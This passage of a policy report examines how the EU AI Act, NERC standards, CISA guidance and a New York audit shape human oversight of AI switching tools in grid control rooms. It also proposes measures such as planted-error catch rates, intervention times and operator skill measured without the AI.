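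None of the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) describes a tool like GridOptions, which recommends switching. The guidelines also predate the July amendment and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A cautious company would treat a switching tool as high-risk until the law is clearer.

### What the Act demands of high-risk tools

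Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system safely.

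Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A grid company that develops its own tool also has the provider's duties.

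A company could meet many of these requirements on paper without making its operators better at catching errors. In the spacecraft experiment on training, students who had only been warned that the aid could fail mostly overlooked the first fault it missed, though a compliance officer would probably have accepted that they were aware of automation bias. The power to override has a similar weakness, since the operator in the four-line example could always have refused to open the line but had no obvious reason to.

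The requirement that people be able to notice anomalies is more promising. A strict regulator could read it as requiring providers to show an independent meter reading beside the AI's prediction, or the time when someone last confirmed each line's status. The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate their AI is, but it sets no standard for how often the AI and the operator together reach the right decision, which is what matters for the grid.

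The Commission still has to write guidelines on applying these two articles, and European standards bodies are working on technical standards. The guidelines or the standards could add a performance test for the people overseeing the software as well as for the software itself.

The European Union's duty on "AI literacy" already applies to every AI tool, whether or not it is high-risk. Companies originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the EU relaxed the rule in 2026, they only have to take measures that support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A grid company therefore has to offer its operators some help in understanding AI, but under this rule it doesn't have to check whether they understand it.

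### A deadline that some tools will miss

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation moved the date for tools in the electricity category to 2 December 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

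Tools already in service on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every installation of the same type and model. If one grid company starts using a switching tool in November 2027, another could install the same unchanged tool in 2029, and neither would have to comply with Article 14.

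It is unclear how the law treats software that its developers keep retraining. Training a model on another year of data may not legally count as changing its design, even if it changes which recommendations the model gets wrong. Operators who had learned the old model's weak spots would have to start again, but the company might have no new legal duty towards them.

### North American standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. None appears to set rules specifically for AI, but some govern the information operators would need to catch an AI error.

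The most relevant standard is TOP-010-1(i), which applies to transmission operators and balancing authorities. It requires them to have procedures for judging the quality of real-time data and to show that quality to their control-room operators. Transmission operators also need similar procedures for the analysis they use to assess the grid. The standard also requires a monitor that notifies control-room operators when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy's control room lacked such a monitor in 2003.

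Whether the standard covers an AI tool depends on what the tool does. If a company used AI to process its alarms, the requirement for a failure monitor would presumably apply. A separate assistant that reads the finished analysis and recommends switching might not be covered. Even where the requirement applies, the monitor would detect that the AI had crashed, but not that its output was wrong.

NERC's security standards restrict access to important control-room computers and set rules for how companies manage changes to them. These rules make it harder for an attacker to tamper with an AI tool, but they do little to help an operator recognise when a tool that is working normally gives bad advice.

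NERC's main publication on the subject is an advisory white paper from November 2024. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, reports that NERC surveyed and interviewed people in the industry and found AI already in use in real-time operations. The paper therefore doesn't argue for or against using AI. It suggests questions for a company to ask before adopting a tool, such as what the tool can do and what has to change in the control room.

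The paper takes a sensible view of how people work with AI. It attributes many early failures of new technology to too little attention to how people and systems interact, and says operators should be able to question the accuracy of an AI's responses. It also warns that a tool frees up an operator's attention only if the company doesn't fill the time with other tasks. British signallers' workload jumps suddenly during disruption, which shows why this matters.

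The white paper deals with narrow tools that work only in the domain they were trained on, such as a solar forecasting tool that would be useless for wind. It includes generative AI, but it came out before Genie's agents began reviewing outage requests in California. NERC and FERC seem to have issued no binding rule on overseeing AI in control rooms since then.

### Advice from security agencies and an audit in New York

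*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other bodies, together representing seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, including the grid. The guidance recommends teaching staff about the risks of AI, testing models continuously and setting up ways to oversee them.

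The risks CISA lists include bypassed safety processes and models that drift over time. Drift is particularly hard for operators to notice. If a tool gradually went from being wrong once in 1,000 recommendations to once in 100, there would be no single failure to notice, and years of good experience would encourage operators to trust it for longer than they should. Regular testing by the company is a better way to find drift than relying on operators.

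The guidance is not legally binding, but a grid company could make parts of it binding by writing them into its contracts. For instance, it could require a supplier to report the tool's error rate every month and announce each update in advance.

New York's regulators are auditing how utilities use AI. The audit doesn't itself impose rules, but state law lets the Public Service Commission order utilities to carry out recommendations from its management and operations audits. If this audit falls under that power, it could lead to binding duties.

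The audit would be most useful here if auditors asked utilities for records of wrong recommendations and how their operators responded. But its reach is limited. Utilities such as Con Edison run their own control rooms, but the New York Independent System Operator runs the state's high-voltage grid as a whole and answers mainly to FERC.

### Who gets the blame

Critics argue that naming a human overseer can make things worse, because the company can call its AI supervised while the blame for failures falls on a person who had neither the time nor the information to prevent them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how little they harm the environment. They cite Ben Green's 2022 argument that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

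They also cite a survey of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person lowered performance. This is a good reason not to assume that an overseer always helps. The finding is weaker evidence against human oversight of grids, because operators are there mainly to prevent blackouts, and an average gives a blackout much the same weight as a small mistake, though nobody has shown that operators are good at preventing blackouts either.

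After the 2003 blackout, NERC faulted FirstEnergy's operators for not suspecting that their alarms were faulty, although the computer staff knew about the server failures and hadn't told them. Operators could be blamed in a similar way for missing an AI tool's error. The log would show that an operator clicked "accept", but there might be no log of the decisions that made the error hard to catch, such as leaving a meter reading off the screen or cutting a position from the night shift.

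A company can give the overseer real power, and grid control is better suited to this than many other uses of AI. Wilson and colleagues argue that most "human in the loop" systems contain no loop, because the decision never feeds back to where the information came from. Grid operators do have a loop, because they can open a line, watch the flows change and often close it again.

Operators have real power over a tool only if there are enough of them to check its recommendations. If a tool makes n recommendations an hour and each takes t minutes to check properly, each hour's recommendations take n × t minutes to check. In a storm with 30 recommendations an hour and four minutes for each, that is 120 minutes, or two people doing nothing else. If one operator is on duty, at least half the recommendations will go through without a proper check, even if someone signs off on them. The company then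 has to add staff, make the tool send fewer recommendations or accept in writing that nobody is checking some of them.

Operators also need clear authority to reject a recommendation or switch off the tool without asking a manager first. They should keep that authority even if they sometimes use it wrongly. If managers reprimand an operator for rejecting advice that turns out to be right, colleagues will learn to accept whatever the tool proposes.

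Logs protect operators as well as helping investigators if they record the tool's inputs, what it displayed and how long the operator had to respond. A log that records only the operator's click would mostly help to assign blame. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short to learn from. A tool that makes one error a month would produce about six examples in that time, which is too few to show which kinds of error operators miss.

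This reply seems right about what companies could do, but the objection fairly describes what the rules allow. An operator with the authority, the time and a complete log can still fail to recognise a wrong line status, and only testing can show whether they would recognise it.

### What a company could measure

The most direct measure of human oversight is the share of planted errors that operators catch in simulator drills, alongside the share of good recommendations they reject. Companies should report the catch rate separately for each kind of error. Suppose a company plants 20 wrong recommendations and 20 dangers that the tool fails to flag, and operators catch 18 of the first and four of the second. The overall rate of 55 per cent would hide the fact that operators caught 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations but only 20 per cent of the unflagged dangers.

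How long operators take to intervene is useful only when compared with the time they have. If five crews take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 minutes to stop a bad switching plan, the average is eight minutes. That is within a ten-minute deadline, even though one of the five crews missed it. The share of crews that meet the deadline is therefore a better measure than the average.

A company should also measure how well operators work without the AI, starting before it introduces the tool and using comparable faults each year. If operators solved 46 of 50 faults at first and 38 of 50 two years later, the company would have reason to suspect that their skills were fading, though it should rule out harder faults and newer staff as the cause. It would also know how well operators were likely to manage when the tool was unavailable.

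| | EU AI Act, for high-risk tools | NERC standards |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person in charge | Required from December 2027 | Required, with or without AI |
| Power to override the AI | Required from December 2027 | No specific rule |
| Logs of what the AI did | Required from December 2027, for at least six months | No specific rule |
| Detection rate for planted errors | Not required | Not required |
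| Time to intervene after an AI error | Not required | Not required |
| Performance with the AI switched off | Not required | Not required |

The EU's training rules for grid operators don't require these last three measures either.

NERC's standard EOP-008-2 is a model for timing operators and testing them without the AI. It requires companies to rehearse the loss of their main control centre every year. They must record how long the backup takes to start working, which can be no more than two hours, and then show that it functions for at least two hours. If the backup centre has the same AI tools, operators can pass this test without working unaided. NERC could prevent this by requiring companies to switch the AI off for one hour of that demonstration.
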